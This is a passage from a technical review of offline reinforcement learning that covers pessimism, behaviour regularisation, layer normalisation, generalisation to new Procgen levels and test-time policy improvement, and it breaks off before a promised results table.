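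A policy can also fail to follow its goal. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on goals at different distances, then tested them all with a perfect planner that supplied only nearby subgoals. Cloned policies trained on distant goals did much worse, even though they only had to reach nearby subgoals in the test. The drop was smaller for policies that also used values.

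Their explanation is that a distant goal gives little information about what to do next. If the logs show three cubes in their final places, any of the three could have moved first. A state from a few seconds after the start would show which one did. With eight cubes, there are 40,320 possible orders. A policy that trains mostly on distant goals may therefore learn to ignore the goal, and keep ignoring it even when it is close.

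To counter this, Zhou, Dong and Kao trained a second policy only on nearby goals and made the main policy respond to changes in the state similarly to the second. On ordinary OGBench data, the success rate rose from 40% to 57% with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three. With four cubes, it rose only from 0% to 3%.

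## Is pessimism still needed with broad data or stable networks?

Pessimism and behaviour regularisation protect a program from wrong value estimates for actions missing from its data. A program may not need this protection if its data contain nearly every action worth considering, or if its network gives reasonable estimates without a penalty. Researchers have tested both possibilities, starting in the same year as the early reports of failure.

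### Learning from an Atari agent's whole history

In 2019, several groups reported that standard algorithms failed offline. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that these algorithms could succeed on a different kind of data. They trained DQN agents online on 60 Atari games, five times per game, and saved everything the agents did, about 50 million steps per run. Each log therefore covered an agent's play from its poor early attempts to its best. New agents then learned from these logs without a pessimistic penalty or a policy constraint.

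In the table, 0% is the score of a random player and 100% is that of the fully trained online agent.

| Offline algorithm | Median score | Games in which it beat the online agent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

QR-DQN predicts the range of possible returns instead of only their average, and random ensemble mixture (REM) trains on random mixtures of many value estimates. The first two rows differ in the *optimiser*, the rule that turns errors into changes in the network's weights. Changing the optimiser raised the median score by more than 28 points, so some of offline DQN's poor performance was unrelated to the data.

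The scores make the offline agents look somewhat better than they should. These agents had five times as many training updates as the online agent, and Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop training by running them in the games, which someone with only logged data could not do.

They also varied the amount of data in five games by keeping a random share of the trajectories. With 10% of a log, or 5 million steps, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the online agent in most of these games. With 1%, their scores collapsed and training could diverge.

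The 10% logs were half the size of those in the Atari benchmark by Fujimoto and colleagues, where standard algorithms did poorly on data from a single policy. This suggests that the variety of the data mattered more than its size, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of games.

Agarwal and colleagues then repeated the final buffer experiment, training new agents on all the data a DDPG agent had collected. A new DDPG agent again did poorly, but TD3 did much better than the original agent and about as well as batch-constrained Q-learning. The poor result in the older experiment was therefore partly due to a weakness of DDPG. However, TD3 has some pessimism because it uses the lower of two Q-estimates in its targets.

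### Exploring first and choosing the task later

Whereas an Atari agent's history is varied by accident, Yarats and colleagues deliberately collected varied data for ExORL. Nine exploration methods each produced a dataset of a million steps. One acted at random, and others sought out states that they predicted badly or had rarely visited. The researchers then added task rewards and trained five algorithms on the data.

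Broad data can correct an overestimate of an action's value, as a new trial would, because each action the exploring agent took has its own training target.

The results fit this explanation. On three tasks (swinging up a pole, making a cheetah-like robot run and reaching with an arm), unmodified TD3 usually beat TD3+BC, CQL and a filtered form of cloning. The order reversed on logs from an agent that had trained on the task itself, and TD3+BC did best. Because TD3 and TD3+BC differ mainly in the cloning term, this reversal is good evidence that the term compensates for narrow data but hurts performance when the data are broad.

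The result is weaker evidence against behaviour regularisation in general. TD3+BC becomes TD3 as the weight on cloning falls to zero, so the result may only mean that the usual weight is too large for exploratory data.

Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory logs with logs from an agent that had learned one task. With 25% exploratory data, TD3 did almost as well on a new task as with 100%. A fairly small share of exploratory data was also enough for TD3 to match TD3+BC on the original task.

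But exploration without a goal has limits. With the robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the deliberate exploration methods, which pushed the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. On the cheetah task, which has more dimensions to explore, the learned policies performed much worse than the best possible policy.

### Worse actions, better coverage

Exploratory data usually contain worse actions than expert data. To find out whether the quality of the actions or their coverage matters more, Park and colleagues collected data with expert policies, adding different amounts of random noise to the actions. They used two tasks, the ant that must reach any given goal in the large maze and the robot hand that turns a pen. As in their other grids, they trained implicit Q-learning (IQL) values and policies on different amounts of data.

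More noise made the logged actions worse, but the resulting policies generally got better. The corridor example suggests why. An expert without noise never strays more than 20 centimetres from the centre line, so its logs do not show how to return from 50 centimetres. A noisy expert gets knocked that far off course and then steers back. If the noise averages to zero, the logged actions in each place are still right on average.

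In the ant maze, the benefit depended on the policy extraction method. When data were scarce, DDPG+BC could make full use of better values, but AWR could not.

Park and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritise coverage over action quality, especially around states the best policy is likely to visit. A noisy expert explores mainly near its own good route, so the result doesn't show that a million steps of aimless behaviour are better than as many steps of expert behaviour.

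The test is also limited to two simulated tasks and one way of learning values. A bad step does little more than delay the ant, but if one wrong movement could break something, adding the same noise might produce mostly failures. Noise adds untried actions as well as new states, so the improvement could come from either. Each policy's extraction method kept it close to the data, so the test supports using broader data but does not show that a program trained on such data can do without regularisation.

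### Stopping divergence without a penalty

When the data is fixed, the network can still be changed. Yue and colleagues traced runaway values to how a plain network extrapolates beyond the data. Far from the data, its output becomes a straight line, so if it slopes upward at the edge of the logged actions, it keeps rising without limit. This leads to self-excitation, in which raising a value raises its own target even more.

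Their remedy was layer normalisation, which ReBRAC also uses. It rescales the signals inside the network, so an extreme action cannot produce extreme signals, and the network's output stays within a limit set by its weights. In their tests, a change at one point affected that point most and more distant points less.

In a Walker2d test with TD3, layer normalisation kept the values stable without a cloning term, but dropout and weight decay did not.

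Layer normalisation can ease the trade-off in behaviour regularisation, as results from the ant mazes show. On one large-maze dataset, diffusion Q-learning with a weak cloning term did well at first, but then its value estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. With a strong term, it copied the poor data too closely to leave the maze. With layer normalisation and the weak term, it learned steadily. Over six mazes, it averaged 80.8 at the end of training, compared with 29.6 without normalisation. The best scores reached during training were much closer, at 87.4 and 75.4, so most of the gain came from keeping what the policy had already learned.

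Layer normalisation helped even more when data were scarce. When Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the steps from nine locomotion datasets, all the algorithms they tested diverged, including the pessimistic and behaviour-regularised ones. Normalisation raised CQL's average score from about 6 to 33 and TD3+BC's from about 8 to 25. With the full datasets, it made little difference to either.

These results show that pessimism and cloning terms had partly been making up for unstable networks, but could not always do so. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AdamO*, that TD3+BC's values stayed stable on one Walker2d dataset but exploded on human demonstrations of turning a pen, despite the cloning term. They traced such collapses partly to Adam, the optimiser most current algorithms use. Replacing it with a modified version made several existing algorithms more stable and raised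 their scores.

### Stable values can still be wrong

A value estimate can be stable but wrong. In the looping state, the estimates settled at about 0.2 when b's estimate rose only half as much as a's, although both true values are 0. A greedy policy would still choose b, because its estimate is slightly higher. If b led off a cliff, this small error would do as much harm as a large one.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), which introduced the algorithm PARS, shows a similar problem in real networks. It examines Q-functions trained with SARSA, whose targets use only logged actions, and looks for the highest-valued action in each state. The next table gives the average size of these highest-valued actions as a share of the largest possible size.

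| Dataset | Logged actions | Highest-valued, plain network | Highest-valued, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Layer normalisation hardly changed which actions got the highest values. In almost every state these were extreme actions, as would be expected if the networks' values kept rising beyond the data, though an extreme action may sometimes be the right one.

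*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (PARS) therefore adds two measures. It multiplies the rewards, which, together with layer normalisation, makes the network distinguish more sharply between logged and distant actions. It also trains the network to give very low values to actions the robot could never perform, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond its limits. This makes the values slope downwards outside the data without directly penalising any possible action. But PARS keeps the cloning term of TD3+BC and uses the lowest of several Q-estimates to train its policy offline.

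The best test of layer normalisation on its own is still the one that removed the cloning term from ReBRAC's policy but kept its normalised network. ReBRAC then failed on most tasks. On D4RL's mostly narrow data, a stable network was therefore useful but not enough. It does make a weaker constraint safer to try, however. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adjusting the constraint's strength during training often made TD3+BC's original network overestimate values and fail, so its method uses a deeper network with layer normalisation.

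### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism often still works when the rewards are wrong, which suggests that it does more than make values more accurate. They replaced the logged rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1, and trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms.

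On some Hopper and Walker2d datasets, policies trained on wrong rewards did much better than both behaviour cloning and the policy that produced the data. A few even beat policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues explain this as a combination of pessimism and a bias in the data. Suppose every logged step earns 0, a pessimistic program counts every step outside the data as −1, and a policy that leaves the data never returns. With a discount of 0.99, leaving after 100 steps has a value of about −37, and leaving after 500 steps about −0.7. The program therefore favours policies that stay in the data as long as possible, even though the logged rewards are all the same. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

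Staying within the data helps only if the behaviour in the data leads to good outcomes. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so the longest trajectories tend to be those in which it walked well. For these tests, the researchers also removed the steps that ended in a fall, so the data contain no falls. Expert data have a similar bias, because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert.

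The effect weakened or disappeared where this bias was missing. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a long episode is no sign of skill, and policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than cloning. The training histories of Hopper and Walker2d contain many good and bad ways to keep an episode going, and with this data the true rewards generally gave better policies. With broader data, the program's results depended more on its rewards. Li and colleagues warn that diverse data can even hurt if the rewards are poor.

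A good score on some D4RL tasks is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned good values. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to see how much its score drops. If an algorithm scores 90 with the true rewards and its lowest score with wrong rewards is 80, the data and the pessimism account for most of the result.

The finding also affects the argument about unseen states. A cloned policy picks actions that are common in the current state, even if they lead to states missing from the data. With pessimism, bootstrapping passes the penalty for leaving the data back to the earlier steps that led there, so a sufficiently pessimistic policy avoids some unseen states as well as unseen actions. Layer normalisation can stabilise the network, but stability alone does not produce this tendency, so it cannot replace this part of pessimism.

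Avoiding unseen states can also help a policy avoid danger. In preliminary tests on a set of safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every step that broke a safety rule and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the remaining data. The resulting policies did about as well as the best specialised methods and rarely broke the rules, except on tasks that involved moving in circles.

### When the data are narrow

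Defenders of pessimism can accept these results and reply that most users don't have such broad data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that even covering all states and actions is often unrealistic, because nobody can change past data. As Jiang and Xie put it, pessimism lets a program compete with any policy that the data cover well.

The early case against pessimism depended on data that is hard to get outside a simulator. The Atari logs recorded all of an agent's trial and error, and ExORL's exploration agents acted without restriction for a million steps. A hospital turns to offline RL because it cannot allow either kind of experimentation. Its doctors mostly give treatments they expect to work, so its records contain few examples of the alternatives.

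Covering every action also quickly becomes impossible as the number of controls grows. With only two settings for each of the robot hand's 24 controls, a single state would have about 17 million possible combinations. Even broad data for such a task can cover only a small, useful region well, and something must still keep the program within it.

Recent experiments that remove the penalty have had mixed results. When Ni and colleagues added heavy penalties to NEUBAY, its scores fell significantly on six of eight low-quality datasets but changed little on mixtures of half-trained and expert data. This is roughly what one would expect if pessimism harms performance most where the logged behaviour is worst.

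There were large exceptions, however. A penalty raised the score on random Hopper data from 24.5 to 48.2, although random data should be among the easiest to learn from without one. On a narrow dataset of human demonstrations of turning a pen, a penalty raised the score from 20.8 to 35.9. Each gain needed a different penalty strength, so a user could not choose how much pessimism to apply from the breadth of the data alone.

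The need for a penalty also changes once the agent can act. In *ANCHOR* (2026), agents first trained offline with CQL and then continued online, learning only from new data. Dropping CQL's penalty at the switch gave final results equal to or better than keeping it on all four tasks, presumably because the agents could now test their overestimates. But every agent had trained offline with the penalty, so the experiment does not show that it was unnecessary at that stage.

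## Does pessimism harm performance in new environments?

Most of the experiments described so far used the same maze or task for training and testing. A delivery robot also has to work in buildings that its logs do not cover. Some researchers suspect that pessimism is a handicap there, because a policy that relies only on logged actions has little basis for choosing what to do when nothing around it matches the logs.

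### New squares and new mazes

A *contextual Markov decision process* is a family of related tasks in which each episode has a fixed context that determines the starting state, the effects of actions or the rewards. In a maze game, the context is the level. The program trains on some levels and then plays others it hasn't practised.

When the robot reaches an unseen square in a familiar maze, it can return to the logged squares, and more logs from that maze could cover the missing one. Pessimism can also help by lowering the value of actions that lead out of the data. In a new maze, by contrast, the robot is outside the data from its first move and has no logged squares to return to. More logs from the old mazes won't cover the new one, so the policy needs a rule that works in any maze.

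A policy that recovers well from small drifts in its training maze may still do badly in a new one, because it may have only memorised the first. A low score in new mazes doesn't necessarily show a failure to generalise either, because the policy may never have learned the training mazes properly.

### Cloning on unfamiliar game levels

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested this on all 16 Procgen games. For each game, they trained an online agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels, then recorded a million steps of its expert play on those levels. They trained several offline methods on these logs, tuned them using 50 other levels and tested them on 100 more. They also made a mixed dataset, in which half the steps came from an earlier version of the agent that scored half as well.

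Behavioural cloning had the highest overall score on both datasets, on both training and new levels. This is surprising for the mixed data, because a method that uses rewards should be able to distinguish better play from worse. The table gives average scores on the mixed data for four of the games.

| Game | Levels | Cloning | BCQ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | training | 9.49 | 3.56 | 2.36 | 4.05 |
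| Miner | new | 6.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Maze | training | 7.80 | 4.73 | 3.77 | 4.53 |
| Maze | new | 4.77 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Heist | training | 6.43 | 2.47 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| Heist | new | 2.37 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Bossfight | training | 5.53 | 7.24 | 7.96 | 7.73 |
| Bossfight | new | 5.13 | 6.69 | 7.91 | 7.12 |

The researchers found a similar pattern in WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. An agent reads an instruction, such as a request for white, water-resistant speakers under $50, and clicks through pages to choose and buy an item. The researchers trained cloning, BCQ and CQL on 398 human demonstrations and tested them on 500 new instructions. Cloning had the highest average score on both old and new instructions. BCQ found a perfect match slightly more often than cloning on the old instructions, but cloning did so most often on the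 new ones. With longer training, all three methods improved on the old instructions and got worse on the new ones.

### One level or many

Offline RL did much better when Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested it on a single level. On mixed data, it matched or beat behavioural cloning in most games, as it had in earlier studies, but cloning still did best on expert data.

This suggests that the problem comes from having many levels, but the amount of data per level also differed. The single-level datasets held 100,000 trajectories, while the 200-level datasets averaged only 5,000 steps per level. Offline RL may just need more data per level than cloning does.

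To separate the effects of variety and quantity, the researchers kept the dataset at 1 million steps and raised the number of levels from 200 to 100,000. Scores on the training levels hardly changed, but every method improved on new levels. When they instead kept 200 levels and raised the dataset from 1 million to 10 million expert steps, scores rose only slightly, and the gap between training and new levels stayed about the same.

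More levels probably help, but part of the gain may have come from better demonstrations. The online agent that produced each dataset had also trained on the larger set of levels, so it may have learned a more general way to play.

Mediratta and colleagues also trained agents on logs sampled from an online agent's whole training history, so the data included play of varying quality. This kind of data had worked well on Atari. But even with 10 million steps, every method scored close to zero, roughly what an agent that cannot see the screen would score, or below, and this was true on the training levels too.

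### Whether pessimism was to blame

Mediratta and colleagues suspect that pessimism harms performance in new environments. They think offline RL behaves poorly in unfamiliar states because it avoids actions that are missing from the training data. A policy trained by behavioural cloning doesn't have this restriction and can copy what the expert did in the most similar training state.

Their results give this explanation little support. On the mixed data, cloning beat BCQ, CQL and IQL on new levels in 12 of the 16 games, and on training levels in the same 12, so the offline RL methods were already behind on the levels they had trained on. The researchers also note that the average drop from training to new levels was similar for all methods, and that in Procgen existing algorithms usually underfit their training levels.

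In the other four games, all three offline RL methods beat cloning on new levels. In two of those games, some of these methods had trailed cloning on the training levels. In Bigfish, for example, CQL scored lower than cloning on training levels (6.53 against 7.81) but higher on new levels (3.64 against 2.89), so it generalised better there despite its pessimism.

A policy can also generalise badly without any pessimism. One method, a clone with memory, predicts the next action from recent states and actions and uses no value estimates. Trained on expert data from Miner, it scored 11.10 on training levels and 1.53 on new ones. The plain clone scored 12.36 and 7.85.

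The tuning is further evidence against the explanation. The researchers tried four strengths for CQL's penalty, from 0.5 to 8, and kept 4 after comparing results on training and validation levels. If weaker pessimism had generalised much better, they would probably have chosen 0.5 or 1. CQL also has no way to detect unfamiliar states during play. Like other Q-learning methods, it takes the action with the highest learned value.

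### What random play would score

Some scores on new levels are so low that they are hard to interpret. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that an agent pressing buttons at random on new levels averaged 1.17 in Miner and 3.15 in Heist. When trained on mixed data, BCQ, CQL and IQL scored below random play in both games, and in Heist even the clone did worse than random play.

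Random play also beat the offline RL methods on Heist's training levels, earning about 3.5 against their 1.60 to 2.47. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test levels and numbers of episodes. But a policy that does worse than random play on the levels it trained on has not learned the game, so its score on new levels is poor evidence about generalisation.

Keshari's experiments also show how a competent policy can score below random play. An online agent in Miner averaged 5.93 on new levels when it drew each action from its predicted probabilities, but only 0.60 when it always took the most probable action. One plausible reason is that an agent without randomness can repeat a failing move forever, while a random one eventually escapes.

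Agents that choose by Q-value normally take the top action every time. If the cloned agents in the Procgen study sampled actions from their predicted probabilities, this difference could explain part of the ranking of cloning and offline RL. Always taking the top action hurt Keshari's agents in Miner, Coinrun and Heist, where cloning beat offline RL, but helped them in Fruitbot and in most runs of Bossfight, where offline RL beat cloning. Keshari tested only agents trained online, so someone would have to rerun the offline methods with both ways of choosing actions to test this explanation.

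### Logs that mix several environments

In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that does not involve pessimism. If a program pools logs from many environments without recording which environment each step came from, the pooled logs look exactly like logs from one average environment. A program that learns values from them will find the best policy for this average environment, but that policy may be bad in the real ones.

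Suppose two buildings look identical from the entrance, and each has three doors. The table gives the reward behind each door, based on an example in the paper.

| Door | Building 1 | Building 2 | Average reward | Reward in the pooled logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The people who made the logs knew their buildings. In building 1, they nearly always went left and occasionally tried the middle door. In building 2, they always went right. The pooled logs therefore contain only successes for the left and right doors and only failures for the middle one. Offline RL chooses left or right and earns 0 on average, although the middle door would earn 0.5.

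Wang and colleagues argue that a clone escapes this problem because it copies the people regardless of reward. But in this example a clone would also go left or right almost every time, so it would hardly do better. The example shows how pooled logs can mislead offline RL, but it doesn't explain why cloning should win. It also fits Procgen only partly, because the screen usually shows much of the level.

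### Pessimism with a guarantee in new environments

If the logs do record which environment each step came from, pessimism can be part of the solution. Wang and colleagues propose *pessimistic empirical risk minimisation* (PERM), which works as follows:

1. Take a candidate policy and estimate its value in each training environment separately, using only that environment's logs.
2. Subtract a penalty at each step, as in pessimistic value iteration.
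3. Average these pessimistic values over the training environments.
4. Choose the policy with the highest average.

They proved that, with high probability, the chosen policy's average loss in new environments is at most about:

√(log N / n) + 2 × (average sum of penalties along the best policy's path)

Here n is the number of training environments, and N measures how many meaningfully different policies the program can choose from. The average in the second term is over the training environments. With a single environment, the bound reduces to the one Jin and colleagues proved.

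The two terms fit the Procgen results on variety and quantity. Collecting ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels can reduce only the penalties. Raising the number of levels from 200 to 100,000 would shrink the first term by a factor of about 22. It would also raise the penalties, because each level would have fewer steps, but in the experiments the reduction in the first term evidently outweighed this increase.

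PERM needs a separate value estimate for every environment, which would mean 200 for each Procgen game. A second algorithm, PPPO, goes through the environments one at a time and shifts the policy a little towards the actions with high pessimistic values in that environment. It then picks one of the resulting policies at random. PPPO's guarantee is weaker and holds with probability at least two thirds.

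The guarantees assume that the training and test environments come from the same source and that every episode starts in the same state. Wang and colleagues compare the learned policy with the best single policy that acts only on the current state. A policy with memory could work out during an episode which environment it is in, and might do much better than either. Their results therefore show that pessimism is compatible with good performance in new environments, but not that it is the best approach.

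### The case for milder pessimism

Other researchers think the amount of pessimism matters. Lyu and colleagues, who proposed mildly conservative Q-learning, argued that some pessimism is necessary but should be as mild as possible. Weltevrede and colleagues cite *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao and colleagues, 2024) as another attempt to generalise better by being less conservative.

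Pessimism could plausibly harm performance in new environments too. A network uses the same weights in every state, so lowering the value of unlogged actions on the training levels also tends to lower it on new levels, where one of those actions may be right. The experiments behind HiP3 give this some support, since optimism worked best on changed tasks.

Milder methods such as mildly conservative Q-learning scored higher than more pessimistic ones, but they were tested in the same environments that produced the data. As Weltevrede and colleagues point out, generalisation in those tests means choosing good actions near the edge of the data. The scores do not show how a milder method would do on a level that isn't in its training data.

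### Symmetry and the amount of pessimism

Weltevrede and colleagues argue that symmetry matters more than the amount of pessimism. Their example is a robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle, and the hand must reach a target at the centre. The arm trains with its shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then has to work from 100 others. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are right, so the best policy treats all shoulder positions alike.

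Two theorems cover a simplified form of training, in which a network learns to copy a given set of pessimistic values and then takes the action with the highest predicted value. The network is infinitely wide and trains until it fits the given values perfectly. The training data contain only states that the best policy visits, and in each state the given value is already highest for a right action.

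The first theorem concerns values that are the same in all the training positions. If the best action's value exceeds the values of the wrong actions by a large enough margin, the network will very probably choose correctly in every new position, however pessimistic the values are.

The second theorem concerns values that differ between positions when they should not. In some tasks, a network that copies such values is almost certain to fail from some new positions. Another network can succeed with values that are far more pessimistic but the same in every position.

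The proof of the second theorem uses a small task in which an agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other two do nothing. With a discount of 0.9, the true values of the three actions are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every position. The table shows what happens if the training values for actions 2 and 3 are too low by 1 in some positions.

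| Position | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (training) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° (training) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° (training) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° (training) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45° (new) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

In the training positions, action 1 has the highest value and no value is too high. If we plot the values of actions 2 and 3 against each other, the four training positions form a square, and a network can fit them with a circle through the square's corners. Halfway between 0° and 90°, the circle bulges past the side of the square and gives action 3 a value of 1.11. The agent then does nothing for ever and earns 0. Pessimistic values in the training positions therefore produce an overestimate between them.

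If the training values for both wrong actions were too low by 100 in every position, the network would have no such pattern to continue. It would rate both wrong actions at about −99 at 45° too, and choose the correct action.

The proof of the second theorem requires pessimism large enough to outweigh any departure of the network from the circle, so the theorem does not show that slight differences between positions do harm.

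The first theorem's proof also does not fully support its claim about unlimited pessimism. One step replaces the size of the pessimistic values with the size of the true ones, on the grounds that pessimistic values are lower. A value of −10 is lower than 1 but larger in size, so the step fails once values drop far below zero. The margin the theorem requires may then have to grow with the pessimism. The second theorem's proof relies on a similar step.

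### Four levels of pessimism

Weltevrede and colleagues tested both theorems on the robot arm, training 50 networks of ordinary size for each setting. The best possible return is about 1. The level of pessimism is the largest amount by which any value is too low.

| Pessimistic values | Positions | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | training | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
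| Symmetric | new | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Not symmetric | training | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Not symmetric | new | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

With symmetric values, the network still did almost perfectly in new positions when the pessimism was ten times the best possible return. The experiment therefore supports the first theorem even where the proof has a gap.

However, the symmetric pessimism in this test was unusually helpful. The researchers lowered the value of every action except the one a trained expert would take. More pessimism therefore widened the gap between the right action and the wrong ones, which probably explains why the scores rose. An offline program is not given the right action, so it lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data, and one of those may be the best.

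When the penalties lacked symmetry, the results favoured mild pessimism. Scores in new positions fell as pessimism grew, although with the most pessimism the network was already failing in the training positions. Real logs rarely cover every position or level equally, so the penalties based on them will usually lack symmetry, and the amount of pessimism may then matter.

### Teaching a policy the symmetry

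One way to restore the symmetry is *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the logged states. Weltevrede and colleagues gave IQL and CQL ten trajectories from a single shoulder position, then added copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. They compared the usual approach, which treats the copies as extra training data, with a *consistency loss*. With this loss, the network trains on the original data and is also penalised for any difference between its outputs for a state and its rotated copy, whether or not either output is right.

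The table gives average returns in new positions over 20 runs.

| Method and data | No copies | Copies as extra data | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, mostly random actions | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, mostly random actions | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

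Augmenting the data with rotated copies helped in every case. Adding the consistency loss improved IQL further, especially on the poorer data. For CQL, the extra gain was clear only on expert data.

These results are good evidence that symmetry helps a policy in new positions, but weaker evidence about pessimism. IQL does not deliberately lower the values of unseen actions, and its results in the table come from applying the copies only to its policy network. When the researchers applied them only to its value networks, the scores were about the same as without copies. The gain for IQL therefore came from how the policy generalised, as in Park and colleagues' experiment with a new description of the ant's position. CQL is a more direct test of pessimism because its policy takes the highest-valued action.

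The method also requires the user to know the symmetry in advance. Rotating one Procgen level does not produce another, so a user would need a different change that leaves the right action the same, perhaps recolouring the background. Mediratta and colleagues suggest combining offline RL with augmentation methods from online RL, many of which alter images in this way. Weltevrede and colleagues leave open whether alterations that do not match a real symmetry of the task, such as added noise, would help as much.

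## Can a policy be improved on the states it meets at test time?

Data augmentation prepares a policy for new states only if the user knows in advance how those states will resemble the logged ones. After deployment, the policy can observe its current state. Ni and colleagues note in their position paper that conservative offline methods rarely train a policy explicitly on unseen states. If such states cause much of the policy's shortfall in performance, extra computation or training on them should raise scores.

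Park and colleagues tested two ways to improve a policy on the states it meets at test time in 2024. Both keep the Q-function frozen after offline training and need no rewards during deployment. They differ from adapting through memory, where a policy learns from the results of its earlier actions.

### Adjusting the action or the policy

*On-the-fly policy extraction* (OPEX) leaves the policy unchanged. It shifts each action the policy proposes in the direction that raises the Q-value fastest:

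a ← a + β × (slope of Q at a)

Here β sets the size of the step. Suppose that in some state the Q-function is −(a − 0.8)², which peaks at 0.8, and the policy proposes 0.5. The slope there is 0.6, so with β = 0.1 OPEX changes the action to 0.56. This is an improvement if 0.8 is the best action. But suppose the Q-function wrongly peaks at 0.2. The slope at 0.5 is then −0.6, and OPEX changes the action to 0.44, further from the best one. OPEX cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the Q-function to adjust the action.

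The step size β also matters. With β = 1 and the correct peak, the action would jump from 0.5 to 1.1, which is as far above the peak as 0.5 is below it. Park and colleagues used values of β from 0.0003 in the kitchen environment to 1 on the ExORL tasks.

*Test-time training* (TTT) changes the policy itself. As the robot moves, the program keeps training the policy to maximise the following, on a mixture of logged states and states it has just visited:

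Q(s, π(s)) − β × (KL divergence between the offline policy and the new one)

The penalty keeps the new policy close to the offline one. If the penalty in the example is (a − 0.5)², the best compromise is 0.65 with the correct peak and 0.35 with the false one. The penalty therefore halves both the possible gain and the possible damage. Unlike OPEX, TTT has an effect that lasts, so it can change what the policy does when it later reaches a similar state.

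Neither method checks whether the Q-function is accurate. If a robot walks into a wall because the Q-function overestimates the value of moving in that direction, the frozen Q-function will still overestimate it on the next attempt.

Park and colleagues tested TTT and OPEX, which needs only one extra line of code, on IQL policies extracted with AWR. They used eight tasks: two ant mazes, two kitchen datasets, two D4RL walking tasks and two from ExORL. On many of these, both methods beat the original policy and best-of-N sampling with 16 candidates, often by a wide margin.

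### Steering an action while it forms

OPEX changes an action after the policy has produced it, which limits what a small step can achieve. In the pillar example, a slight adjustment cannot turn a route on the left into one on the right. A flow policy produces its action gradually from random noise, so a program can intervene before the side is determined.

Q-guided flow, a June 2026 method from Zhou and colleagues, improves a cloned policy at test time. Its Q-function has learned the values of finished actions, but the intermediate actions the flow produces are still partly noise, so the Q-function's gradient at those actions may be meaningless.

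One alternative is to run the flow model to the end and pass the gradient back through every step. This is expensive, and Zhou and colleagues found that tiny changes in the half-formed action could greatly change the resulting direction. They use a shortcut instead. At each of ten steps, the program does the following:

1. Take the direction in which the flow model would move the current action.
2. Follow it in a straight line for all the remaining time, which gives an estimate of the finished action.
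3. Find the slope of the Q-function at that estimate.
4. Add the slope, multiplied by a guidance weight, to the model's direction and take one small step.

Suppose the process is 40% complete, the current action is 0.2 and the model's direction is 0.5. The estimated finished action is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose also that the Q-function peaks at 0.8 and its slope at the estimated action is 0.6. With a guidance weight of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the next action is 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.31, compared with 0.25 without guidance.

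The estimate is crude at first because, starting from pure noise, a well-trained flow model points towards the average of the logged actions, which in the pillar example is the pillar itself. The estimate improves as the action takes shape. The shortcut also ignores how a change in the half-formed action would alter the finished one. Zhou and colleagues tested more exact versions of both approximations, but they did worse, apparently because their gradients were noisier. Running the whole flow also seemed to hurt because the result stayed too close to the data.

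The main tests used OGBench datasets of 100 million steps, with the policy choosing five actions at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five tasks in each environment. All four methods use the same IQL Q-function. The last, EDP, trains its policy on logged states, using a behaviour-cloning term and maximising the Q-value of an estimate of the finished action.

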